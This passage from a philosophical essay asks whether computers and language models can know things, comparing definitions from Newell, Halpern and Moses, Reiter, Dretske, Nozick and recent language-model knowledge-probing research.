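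Suppose a booking program's goal is to get a traveller to Berlin as late as possible tonight, and it picks the 22:14 train. An observer could have predicted this choice by ascribing to the program the knowledge that the last train leaves at 22:14, without knowing how it stores train times. A timetable on the wall has no goals and selects nothing, so the principle gives no reason to ascribe knowledge to it. Newell also denied that knowledge is any particular structure inside the machine. A good chess player can answer endless questions about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, or once the bishop has gone, and no list of stored sentences contains all the answers. The player's knowledge depends on stored data together with the processes that use them.

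But Newell's definition doesn't require knowledge to be true. If the last train leaves at 21:50, an observer who ascribes to the program the "knowledge" that it leaves at 22:14 will predict the program's choice just as well. Newell accepted this, writing that his field treats all knowledge as fallible and that, by philosophers' standards, it deals only in beliefs. He also accepted that the knowledge level often fails to predict what an agent will do. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which door hides a tiger and which hides the rival who would marry her lover, and she signals to him which one to open. Even if we knew everything she knows, we couldn't predict which door she would choose. Newell noted that his view was close to Daniel Dennett's, a form of interpretivism, but he thought the knowledge level exists in the machine and not just in the observer's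 interpretation.

### States that a component cannot tell apart

Network engineers need a stricter sense of "know". If a computer wrongly records a packet as delivered and deletes its copy, the data may be lost for good. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a definition, adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, under which a computer can know only what is true. This definition later became the basis of *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi.

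A *run* is one possible history of the whole system, and a *state* is a run at a given moment. In each state a component has a *view*, for instance a record of the messages it has sent and received. Then:

Component *i* knows *p* in state *s* if and only if *p* is true in every possible state in which *i* has the same view as in *s*.

Suppose a railway's central computer, the sender, sends one message to a computer on the platform, the receiver. The network may lose the message. If the message arrives, the receiver sends back one acknowledgement, which the network may also lose. Once everything that will arrive has arrived, there are three possible states:

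| State | What happened | Sender's view | Receiver's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network lost the message | Sent message, no reply | Nothing |
| 2 | The message arrived, but the network lost the acknowledgement | Sent message, no reply | Message |
| 3 | Both arrived | Sent message, got reply | Message |

Let *p* be "the message arrived". In state 2, *p* is true, but the sender doesn't know it, because its view is the same as in state 1, where *p* is false. The receiver knows *p* in state 2, because the only other state where it has the same view is state 3, where *p* is also true. In state 3 the sender knows *p* as well, but the receiver doesn't know that the sender knows, because it can't tell from its records whether the acknowledgement arrived.

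A second acknowledgement would tell the receiver that the first had arrived, but the sender wouldn't know whether the second had. Halpern and Moses use this to explain an old puzzle about two generals who can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will attack at the same time. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough. Whoever sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the other general would have to attack whether it arrived or not. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning removes the one before it, until none are left. But with no messages, they wouldn't attack. So no plan can guarantee a joint attack, even if every message gets through.

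Under this definition, whatever a component knows is true, because the actual state is always among those that the component can't tell apart from it. The definition doesn't require belief or reasons. Halpern and Moses note that a component can know something in their sense without being "aware" of it and without computing anything. If the railway prints a correct timetable in every possible state, then the sheet on the wall knows when the last train leaves. It also knows that 84 is not prime, since that is true in every state. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between the clerk and the timetable. Halpern and Moses say that no single interpretation of "know" is correct for computers and that engineers should choose one to suit the application, so they would not see this as a mistake.

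A group can know something that none of its members knows. If two programs are each waiting for the other to finish, neither may know that they are stuck, but anyone who knew everything both programs know could work it out. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge, and logicians still study it, as the title of *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) shows.

What the sender knows depends on which states are possible. Suppose noise on the line could produce a signal that looks exactly like an acknowledgement. That adds a fourth state, in which the network lost the message but the sender received a false acknowledgement. The sender in state 3 then no longer knows that its message arrived, although nothing about the sender has changed. This is true even if such noise is extremely rare.

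### Knowing too much

A component that knows *p* in this sense also knows that it knows *p*, and if it doesn't know *p*, it knows that it doesn't. The same isn't true of people. If Radford was right about Albert, the quiz contestant who thought he was guessing, Albert knew when Queen Elizabeth died without knowing that he knew.

Knowledge defined this way is also closed under implication. If a component knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, it knows *q*, however hard *q* is to work out. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. For example, some encryption systems publish a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Any computer that has received the number "knows" the primes, because they are the same in every state in which it has received that number. Yet the encryption is secure only because nobody can find the primes in a reasonable time.

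This excess can be harmless, or even helpful. If a component can't perform a task even with everything it knows in this generous sense, no program will let it do so, which is how Halpern and Moses can prove that a problem has no solution. Newell instead accepted closure as a rough approximation. He thought it was good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures, but poor for predicting what she will know soon after seeing unfamiliar axioms.

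Fagin and Halpern proposed a fix in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). They gave each agent, in each state, a list of sentences it is "aware" of. The agent explicitly knows *p* if it knows *p* in the old sense and *p* is on its list. The computer that received the large number doesn't explicitly know the primes if the sentence stating them isn't on its list.

The repair works mainly because the modeller is free to choose the list. She might include the sentences whose terms the agent has met, or those it can check within an hour. Unless she adds a rule against it, a list can contain "A and B" but not "B and A". It can also contain false sentences, such as "Bonn is the capital of Germany", so awareness in this sense differs from awareness of a fact, which requires the sentence to be true. It also differs from conscious experience and from awareness that one knows something.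 McCarthy had already stretched the word similarly by explaining awareness as belief in certain sentences. The meaning of "the program knows *p* and is aware of *p*" therefore depends on the writer's definitions.

### What a database knows

Users usually query a database about the world, for example to find out who teaches a course. Hector Levesque argued in the early 1980s that users should also be able to ask what the database knows, and designed a logic with an operator K to express such questions. Reiter took up the idea in *What Should a Database Know?* (1992). In an earlier abstract with the same title, Reiter imagines a database with three entries: John teaches Math 100, someone teaches CS 100, and either Mary or Sue teaches Psych 100.

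If a user asks whether anyone teaches Psych 100, the answer is yes, Mary or Sue. If she asks whether there is a *known* teacher of Psych 100, the answer is no. The difference is one of word order in the logic:

- K ∃x Teach(x, Psych100): the database knows that someone teaches the course.
- ∃x K Teach(x, Psych100): there is someone of whom the database knows that they teach it.

People make the same distinction when they know that somebody has taken the last biscuit but not who.

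Reiter used K to explain the rules that a database must satisfy. Suppose a company requires a social security number for every employee, and its database contains only the entry that Mary is an employee. The entry is logically consistent with the rule, because Mary may well have a number that isn't recorded, but the database should still fail the check. Requiring the rule to follow logically from the entries would also be wrong, because an empty database would then fail even though it lists no employee without a number. Reiter concluded that the rule is about what the database knows. For every known employee, the database must contain a known number.

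∀x (K emp(x) → ∃y K ss#(x, y))

In this sense, a database knows whatever follows from its entries. If a clerk enters the wrong teacher for Math 100, the database "knows" that the wrong person teaches it, because the logic doesn't check the entries against who actually teaches the course. K still distinguishes knowing that someone teaches a course from knowing who does, but it doesn't require what is known to be true. Database researchers have continued to use K this way, and *Epistemic Integrity Constraints for Ontology-Based Data Management* defines integrity constraints in terms of an information system's "knowledge state".

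A database can also count as knowing something because an entry is missing. If an airline's database has no record of a direct flight from Turin to Malta, a program will usually report that there isn't one. The records alone imply neither that the flight exists nor that it doesn't, so the database knows neither. Under the closed-world assumption, which Reiter introduced in 1978, a program may conclude that a positive statement is false if it doesn't follow from the database, and the database then counts as knowing that there is no such flight.

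The clerk in the railway station reasons in the same way. No row of her timetable marks the 22:14 as the last train to Berlin. She infers it because there is no later row and the timetable is supposed to be complete. If the railway adds a special train at 23:00 without announcing it, her inference fails, and so does the database's. The assumption also fails when an entry leaves open which of two facts is true. One of Reiter's entries is that either Mary or Sue teaches Psych 100, but it doesn't follow from his entries which of them does. A program that applied the rule to each of them would conclude that neither teaches it, which contradicts that entry.

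### Dretske on information

The philosopher Fred Dretske also wanted a theory that could start from signals and instruments, but he kept the requirement of belief. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he proposed that a signal *r* carries the information that *p*, for a receiver with background knowledge *k*, only if *p* is certain given *r* and *k* but not given *k* alone:

P(*p* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*p* | *k*) < 1.

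For Dretske, someone knows that *p* if the information that *p* causes or sustains her belief that *p*. In the railway network, the acknowledgement carries the information that the message arrived, so long as noise can't produce the same signal. Carrying information in this sense is close to what Halpern and Moses call knowledge. Dretske also requires a belief, so the sender wouldn't know that the message had arrived until the acknowledgement caused it to believe so. The timetable can carry the information that the last train leaves at 22:14, but it doesn't know this because it has no beliefs.

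Dretske required a probability of 1 because he thought information should survive being passed on. Suppose 99% were enough, and a hundred clerks passed on a departure time, each with an independent 1% chance of garbling it. Every clerk would count as having informed the next, but the chance of the correct time reaching the end of the chain would be only about 37%. One objection is that no real instrument or witness is perfect, so hardly anyone would know anything. Dretske replied that only relevant possibilities count. An engineer can learn the voltage from a voltmeter even though its wiring might have failed, as long as such a failure is not a real possibility in the circumstances. This is reasonable, but the theory then needs an account of which possibilities are relevant, much as Halpern and Moses need a list of possible states.

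### Trying the definitions on a language model

Nobody has such a list of possible states for a language model. Suppose someone uses the definition for computer networks to decide whether a pre-trained model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If she includes only states in which Berlin is the capital, the model knows it, but so does a model with random weights or any other object. If she includes a state in which Germany moved its capital to Bonn after training ended, the model doesn't know, because its weights and the user's question are the same in that state as in the actual one. If she includes only states in which the training text was accurate and up to date, the weights would presumably differ depending on which city was the capital, so the model would know. But the definition doesn't depend on what a component does with its view, so the model would still count as knowing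 even if it always answered "Paris".

An engineer who designs a communication protocol can defend her list of possible states because she wrote the rules that the computers follow and can say what may happen to a message. No such rules connect the facts about Germany, everything people have written about them and the weights that result from training. Whether the network knows something would therefore depend on which states someone chose to list. Nobody has a list of possible states for the clerk either, so the lack of one doesn't show that the network lacks knowledge.

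Halpern and Moses say their definitions extend easily to programs that toss coins, and one can assign probabilities to runs, so chance alone is not the problem. But a language model's probabilities are about which token comes next. If it gives "Berlin" a probability of 97% after "The capital of Germany is", the other 3% may go mostly to words such as "a" or "the", which could begin a true sentence. The 97% is therefore not the probability that Berlin is the capital, which is what Dretske's condition concerns.

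The database definitions don't fit the network either. Levesque's K applies to a set of sentences and what follows from them, and the weights contain no sentences. The closed-world assumption doesn't apply because there are no records that could be missing. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token even when asked about flights from a city that doesn't exist.

McCarthy's and Newell's definitions are easier to apply, because an observer can use them without a list of states or stored sentences. But under Newell's definition, the knowledge she ascribes to a system depends on the goal she assumes it has. Completing the sentence with "Berlin" shows that a pre-trained network knows what people write if its goal is to continue text as its sources would, but that it knows something about Germany if its goal is to state facts. The goal is easier to identify when a traveller asks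 an assistant to book a seat, because the request supplies one. If the assistant finds no flight in the airline's database and books a train instead, an observer using Newell's definition can say that it knew there was no flight, even if there was one that the airline had forgotten to enter.

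## Operational definitions of knowledge for language models

Several researchers have defined knowing operationally, by counting a language model's right answers to questions. In the most lenient test, the model fills in a single blank. Stricter tests also take into account the other answers the model might have given, or what its answer depends on. They count fewer lucky guesses as knowledge, but they may also fail people who plainly know the fact.

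### Filling in a blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) gave the definition that many later researchers adopted. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, and Florence. Under this definition, a pre-trained model knows the fact if it can fill in the missing word in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___", a format called a cloze test.

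The best model Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, which Google had released the year before. They wrote one sentence pattern for each relation and had every model rank the same set of about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap. A model passed if it ranked the right word first. The test suits BERT well because BERT guesses a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Across 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, BERT-large passed for 32.3% of the facts on average. For relations that pair each subject with its own object, such as countries and their capitals, the figure was 74.5%. On a separate set of facts about people, it got only 1.4% of birth dates right. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers kept using this definition of knowledge.

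Many of the test's items can be guessed. Someone who had never heard of the London Jazz Festival could still complete "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". A program that always gave the same answer for each relation could have scored up to 22% on the Wikidata facts. Researchers soon amended the test, and *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) lists several of the changes: some researchers looked for better wordings, others added negated sentences, and Poerner and colleagues removed questions that were easy to guess. According to *CoLAKE* (2020), removing those questions lowered a smaller BERT's score from 32.5% to 23.3% on the Wikidata facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on the facts about people.

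The test also marks some answers wrong that seem good. BERT-large put the politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, but the answer key had "Labor". For "Birds have ___", it ranked "wings" above the required "feathers".

The most common objection to the cloze definition is that a model can meet it with one lucky wording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model might complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg". By this definition, the model would still know the capital. We would probably say that a person who answered this way had no firm idea.

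Petroni and colleagues knew that the wording mattered. They argued that a single pattern still gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since another pattern might bring out more. They also pointed out that a traditional database has only one name for each relation, so a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for". Later results seem to support the lower-bound argument, since *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that varied prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. But a score is a lower bound on knowledge only if the right answers come from knowledge, and some of these were guesses. If success with any one wording is enough, trying more wordings also gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

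### Many answers instead of one

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) defines knowledge by sampling ten answers to the same question and having another language model judge which are correct. The model being tested counts as knowing the fact if its correct answers, taken together, are at least as common as any single wrong answer. The share of correct answers also serves as a measure of the model's confidence.

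This makes the result depend less on chance than a single sample would, but the method is more lenient than it sounds. A model that answered "Berlin" once and named nine different wrong cities would count as knowing the capital of Germany, with a confidence of 10%, because no wrong city came up twice. The method also groups wrong answers only if their text is identical, but counts all correct answers together however they are worded. A model could therefore give the same wrong answer six times in slightly different words and still pass with four correct ones.

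Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare the whole range of plausible answers. On their definition, a model knows a fact to the degree that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. One pairs every correct answer *a* to a question *q* with every plausible incorrect answer *b*, and checks whether the model gives *a* the higher score:

K_q = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of all pairs)

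S is any method of getting a score from the model. The average of K_q over all wordings of the question measures how well the model knows the fact. If the average is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to S.

The definition allows for different scoring methods because Gekhman and colleagues wanted to find out whether models know things that they don't express. They used three methods that rely only on the model's output probabilities. Two measure how likely the model is to write the answer, with one adjusting for the answer's length. The third measures how likely the model is to reply "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer. They compared these with a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. They trained the classifier on separate questions so that it could not learn the answers itself.

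They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, three fairly small models with publicly available weights, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma scored the answers as follows.

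| Answer | Correct? | Chance of writing it | Chance of calling it true | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

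Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the correct one higher in three pairs, while the classifier put it higher in all eight. By the internal measure, then, Gemma had perfect knowledge of who makes the bus, although it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in a thousand attempts.

The internal method found more knowledge than any other method across all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced the correct answer.

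These results show that the networks contain information about the answers that their output doesn't reveal, but it is less clear that this information is hidden *knowledge*. The classifier gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, and "Volvo Buses" less than 50%. It ranked the answers in the right order, but a person who thought each answer more likely wrong than right would not believe any of them, so she wouldn't know which was true on the traditional account. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state usually recognises the word when she hears it, but when Gemma had to judge the proposed answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score.

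The researchers added and trained the classifier that ranks the answers, as with the probes for singular and plural, and the network doesn't use it when it answers. If knowing is an ability, as Kenny thinks, the ability to rank the answers may belong to the network and classifier together. This ability was of some use, since average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to choose among the thousand answers.

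The ranking definition is stricter than the cloze test because a model with perfect knowledge must rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, under every wording of the question. It is also more lenient, because the model never has to give a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, since sampling and marking so many answers takes a lot of computation, so they did not test whether a model's success depended on the wording. They also left out related facts, so a model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France but not that Paris is in France.

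### Five definitions borrowed from philosophy

Fierro and colleagues thought that researchers had been defining knowledge by what seemed intuitively reasonable, and turned to epistemology for help. They adapted five definitions to language models:

1. *True belief with closure.* The proposition is true and the model believes it. The model also believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false.
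2. *Justified true belief.* The proposition is true, the model believes it, and there is some account of why.
3. *Basic knowledge.* The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank".
4. *Intellectual virtue.* The proposition is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth.
5. *Predictive success.* The model probably has a true belief in the proposition and in the relevant propositions that follow from it.

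Under one definition, a model believes a proposition if it is highly confident in it compared with the alternatives. The comparison is needed because a model may give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence.

True belief with closure comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argued that knowledge needs no justification if one has a good account of belief. In his view, a lucky guess isn't knowledge because it isn't a belief, and nobody can hold one belief in isolation from all others. According to Fierro and colleagues, most research on what models know relies loosely on this definition, since it counts true answers as knowledge without checking what else the model believes. If researchers did check, every model would fail, and so would every person, because someone who knew the axioms of geometry would have to believe all the theorems. The definition also counts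 some cases as knowledge that it shouldn't. Suppose a man takes all his beliefs from a fortune-teller, and by chance has picked one whose statements are true and consistent. He would meet the definition, even though he has no reason to believe any of them.

Justified true belief leaves out the closure requirement, but it requires deciding what counts as a justification for a language model. Fierro and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including a chain of reasoning that the model writes out, citations, and methods for tracing an answer back to particular training texts, but they say it is unsettled which of these are valid. The main danger is that a model may write a convincing rationale that had nothing to do with its answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Miles Turpin and others in which details of the prompt led a model to a wrong answer, which it then justified plausibly.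 A test that accepts any plausible rationale therefore measures how well the model writes rationales. Requiring a rationale at all would also deny knowledge to chicken-sexers, who can't say how they tell male chicks from female ones.

One can avoid this difficulty by looking at how a model responds to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) uses a standard idea from probability theory, that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than without it:

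P(H | E) > P(H)

A perfectly rational believer would ignore irrelevant evidence and leave the probability of H unchanged. The models were confident and accurate when given relevant evidence, but their confidence was low when the evidence was irrelevant. A distracted person might react in the same way, so this hardly shows that the models have no beliefs. The result also concerns evidence supplied with the question, whereas most of what a pre-trained network can output about Berlin comes from training texts that it no longer has.

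The definition of basic knowledge gives researchers very little to test. On one reading, everything a model writes is in its knowledge bank, so a model that writes that Hamburg is the capital of Germany knows it. That can't be right if only true things can be known. On another reading, the network stores what it knows in a separate part that researchers could find and read. Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found such a part. Some engineers have added special layers for facts, but it was unclear whether definite statements could be read from those layers either.

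The virtue definition adapts Zagzebski's answer to the Gettier problem. She describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man because the evidence is fabricated. If someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, the judge sentences the right man, but not because of his good judgement. In the same way, a true belief isn't knowledge if good thinking didn't lead to its being true. Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to test a model for this. One partial test is to remove essential words from a question. If the model still answers correctly, it was probably guessing. This test would detect the guess in the London Jazz Festival example. Taken literally, though, their definition also denies knowledge to a railway clerk who checks the timetable partly to keep her job, since she isn't motivated *only* by truthfulness.

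Predictive success, a standard that Fierro and colleagues trace to J. L. Austin, is easier to meet than full closure. A model that knows which club Lionel Messi plays for should also get his league and country of residence right, but it needn't work out every consequence. Researchers who edit facts in neural networks already test whether related facts change too. The result depends largely on who decides which facts are relevant. Almost any model passes if the list of facts is short enough, while a child who has only just learned the name of Germany's capital fails if it is too long.

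Fierro and colleagues apply their definitions to Llama 3 in an example about the platypus, and the model fails true belief with closure but passes justified true belief and predictive success. Suppose a model says the platypus is a mammal and explains that it feeds its young on milk. It also correctly says that the platypus has fur and lays eggs. If it then agrees that all mammals give birth to live young, it contradicts itself and fails strict closure. It has still given a good reason, though, and most of its relevant answers are right. Strictly, the model should also fail predictive success, because that definition requires that the model "probably" has true belief with closure, and here we know that it doesn't. The example works only under the looser explanation that Fierro and colleagues give in words, which limits closure to what is relevant.

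The names they attach to the definitions need some caution. They credit justified true belief to Nozick and write that Gettier was challenging him. But Gettier published his cases in 1963, and Nozick's 1981 theory was meant to improve on justified true belief. He replaced justification with other conditions, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Williamson also doesn't propose that people have a knowledge bank. Knowledge requires truth on his view, so a store that may contain falsehoods is a poor match for it. This doesn't affect whether the tests are useful, but a model that passed them would not necessarily have knowledge as Nozick or Williamson defines it.

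Fierro and colleagues also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists and got 105 responses. About half the respondents described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The two groups also preferred different definitions of knowledge, which Fierro and colleagues think may explain the disagreement about the models. That is plausible, but people's views of the models could also influence which definition they prefer, since someone convinced that chatbots know nothing has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes them.

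The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so 11% of the philosophers is roughly six people, and about one more computer scientist said yes than said no. People who answer a survey on this subject also may not be typical of their professions. The result is good evidence that experts disagree, but we can't infer from it how most philosophers or computer scientists would answer.

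### If the fact had been different

The theory for which Nozick is actually known gives a way to test whether an answer is connected with the fact. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of his 1981 book, states four conditions for a subject S to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

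When a belief meets the last two conditions, Nozick says it *tracks* the truth. Condition 4 goes beyond requiring that p is true and that S believes it, because S must also believe p in slightly different situations where p is still true. Neither condition covers every conceivable situation. Condition 3 concerns only what S would believe in the situations that would, or might, have come about if p had been false.

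Nozick tried the third condition on a case like Gettier's. In it, he has strong evidence that a particular one of the two people in his office owns a Ford. That person doesn't, but the other one, a stranger to him, does. His belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and justified. Yet he would still have believed it if the stranger hadn't owned one either, so by that condition he doesn't know it.

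Suppose a pre-trained network says Berlin is the capital of Germany, and that we treat its disposition to give this answer as a belief for now. As with Burundi, people would have written different texts if the fact had been different. If reunified Germany had made Bonn its capital in 1990, the network would almost certainly have learned to answer "Bonn", so it meets condition 3.

Condition 4 fails when a correct answer depends on how the question is worded. If the network answers "Berlin" to one form of the question and "Hamburg" to another, then a slightly different wording would have produced the wrong answer while Berlin remained the capital. Tracking therefore explains the problem with lucky wordings. The cloze test was criticized for ignoring such nearby cases.

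Condition 3 deals with guesses. The cloze test included Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, and BERT-large gave "Rome" and "Florence" almost identical scores. Suppose another network answers "Florence" only because the name sounds Italian and Florence is a likely Italian city. It doesn't know where Conti was born, because it would still have answered "Florence" if he had been born in Naples. A network that learned his birthplace from a biography might know it, because the biography would then have given Naples as his birthplace.

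A fact that changed after training is more complicated. Messi left Paris Saint-Germain and joined Inter Miami in the summer of 2023. A network whose training text ended that spring, and which has no access to the news, would still answer "Paris Saint-Germain" if asked in the autumn where Messi plays. That is false, so the network doesn't know where he plays, on any theory of knowledge. In early June the answer was still true, but Messi's contract was about to end, and the network would have given the same answer if he had already left. Arguably, then, it had stopped knowing before its answer became false. A sailor who went to sea in the spring and heard no news would be in the same position.

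Germany could also have moved its capital after the training text ended, and the network would still have output "Berlin". Nozick's condition requires only a judgement about how close this possibility is, whereas the definition for computer networks requires a list of possible states. Capitals rarely move without years of public debate, while football transfers are far more common. The theory therefore allows a network to know a country's capital but not a footballer's current club, which is roughly what we would say about the sailor. However, people won't always agree on which possibilities are close.

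Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that once training has fixed a network's weights, new changes in the world can't affect what the network writes. The network can still benefit from earlier corrections, such as an editor fixing an encyclopedia error before the network was trained on it. By contrast, new changes can affect the answers of an assistant that searches today's news. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more broadly than Nozick, for whatever regularly helps a system get things right, and doesn't offer it as a definition of knowledge.

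The distinction is still useful here because the same sentence can track the truth in one case but not in another. In one of Reynolds's examples, a report states that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the number came from a properly calibrated instrument, a different amount of lead would have produced a different number. A network without access to the measurement might write the same sentence because 3.2 mg is a typical figure for such reports. Even if the figure were correct, the network would still have written 3.2 mg if the sample had contained 5 mg.

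An engineer can partly test whether an assistant tracks the time of the last train to Berlin by changing the departure time in a test copy of the railway's database and asking again. If the assistant still gives the old time, it wasn't using the database. For a pre-trained network, the engineer would have to train another network on altered texts, which is expensive for a large model. Both tests show only whether the answer depends on the written record. Whether that record reflects the actual trains depends on how the railway maintains it.

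Luck can also enter through the choice of texts. In a case Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's death in their first edition, then falsely deny it in later editions. Everyone who reads the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person misses it and goes on believing the truth. Nozick says this person doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denial if he had read it. A network would be in the same position if its developers had happened to stop collecting text after the first edition but before the denials.

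Tracking may also exclude too much. Suppose a clerk believes that an express train has passed the next station because it left on time an hour ago and passes there every day. If the train had broken down first and nobody had told her, she would still believe that it had passed. By condition 3 she doesn't know that it has, though most people would say she does. Critics have used cases like this to argue that the condition rules out much of what we know by generalising from experience. Much of what a language model gets right may also depend on generalising.

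The third condition doesn't help with arithmetic. There is no situation in which 84 is prime, and so none in which a model could be wrong to say that it isn't, which leaves only the fourth condition as a test. Nozick's theory also conflicts with true belief with closure. The teaching site Philosophy A Level explains that on his theory a person can know that she has hands, and know that this implies she isn't a brain in a vat whose experiences are all illusions, without knowing that she isn't one, because if she were, she would still believe that she wasn't. An inconsistent model might therefore know a fact by Nozick's definition but not by the strictest of the five.

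### The test and what it tests

A program that only stored the cloze test's 34,000 Wikidata items with their answers would get every item right. By the cloze definition it would know 34,000 facts, but most people would say it knows them no more than an answer key does.

This is a case of a general objection to operational definitions, that passing a test is evidence of knowing but isn't what knowing consists in. Richard Heck (2009) drew a similar distinction on a question-and-answer website, replying to someone who doubted whether we can tell when Nozick's conditions hold. Heck observed that water is H2O, but one can know that something is water without knowing that it is H2O. What a thing is can differ from how we recognise it. Similarly, when a pupil answers "Vienna", the teacher learns something about what the pupil knows, but the spoken word is not itself that knowledge.

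The people who propose the tests often write as if knowing something takes more than producing the right answer. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT's good results may not come "for the right reasons", because it may have picked up which names tend to appear together. Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a model produced the correct answer but the classifier failed to pick it out, and they suggest that the model may have been guessing rather than knowing.

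An operationalist can reply that nobody has an agreed account of what knowing is, so no one can meet a demand for the real thing. Gekhman and colleagues defend their definition partly on the grounds that it comes with a clear procedure, which other researchers can repeat and criticise. A definition may also improve with use. Doctors once recognised a fever by touch, then by thermometer, and Reynolds notes that they later revised their thresholds and even their estimates of normal body temperature. The thermometer was useful long before these were settled. Similarly, researchers can move from a single fill-in-the-blank prompt to many wordings of it, and then to tests of related facts. This is a good reason to use operational definitions in research, but it treats them as instruments for finding something out, which is what the objection says they are.

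Another reply is to assess what the system writes instead of the system itself. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, calls this a functional epistemology. He denies that language models have knowledge or beliefs, but holds their statements to the standards for claims to know. An assistant that tells a customer her parcel will arrive on Tuesday, without access to any delivery records, has made an unjustified claim whether or not it has a mind. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also defines knowledge in terms of outputs. An output corresponds to knowledge if it is true and supported by both the human reader's experience and a reliable process. Such standards are useful to the customer, but they don't tell her whether the assistant knows anything, which DeVilling treats as a separate question.

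A bolder operationalist could deny that any further question remains once a machine passes every test we apply to people. We credit the clerk with knowing the train times because she answers well, notices mistakes and acts accordingly, and no one has looked inside her head. The objector may answer that we also know that the clerk is a human being who learned the times much as we would have. There is also the matter of how the operationalist chooses her tests. She can exclude the program that stores 34,000 answers by adding questions that it doesn't contain, but her reason for adding them would be that the program passed the old test without knowing anything.

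## The case that language models know in the ordinary sense

Teachers treat right answers in an exam as evidence that a pupil knows the subject, without needing a definition of knowing. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) recommend treating chatbots the same way. They conclude that ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France, just as a person might, and that it also has beliefs, goals and intentions.

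### From an answer to a mind

They start from what users observe. When a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells her the answer is Paris. It can also plan her weekend there, tell jokes and accept corrections, for instance that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*.

The next premise is a set of links between mental capacities:

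- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Whatever reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Whatever knows something also believes it.
- Whatever answers questions acts, because answering is an action.
- Whatever acts has intentions, and therefore goals.
- Whatever can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

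Cappelen and Dever conclude that language models have the full set of cognitive states, including knowledge, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They set consciousness aside. Their argument also fits Williamson's view that knowledge can't be assembled from parts, since it infers knowledge directly from the models' answers and then infers belief from knowledge.

The links are rules of evidence and can have exceptions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him of murder, although he could be innocent. Similarly, Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a giant table, shows that something could answer well without having a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that this possibility doesn't weaken the evidence about ChatGPT. A sceptic would have to find a feature that people have and Block's machine lacks, then show that minds need it and that language models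 lack it too.

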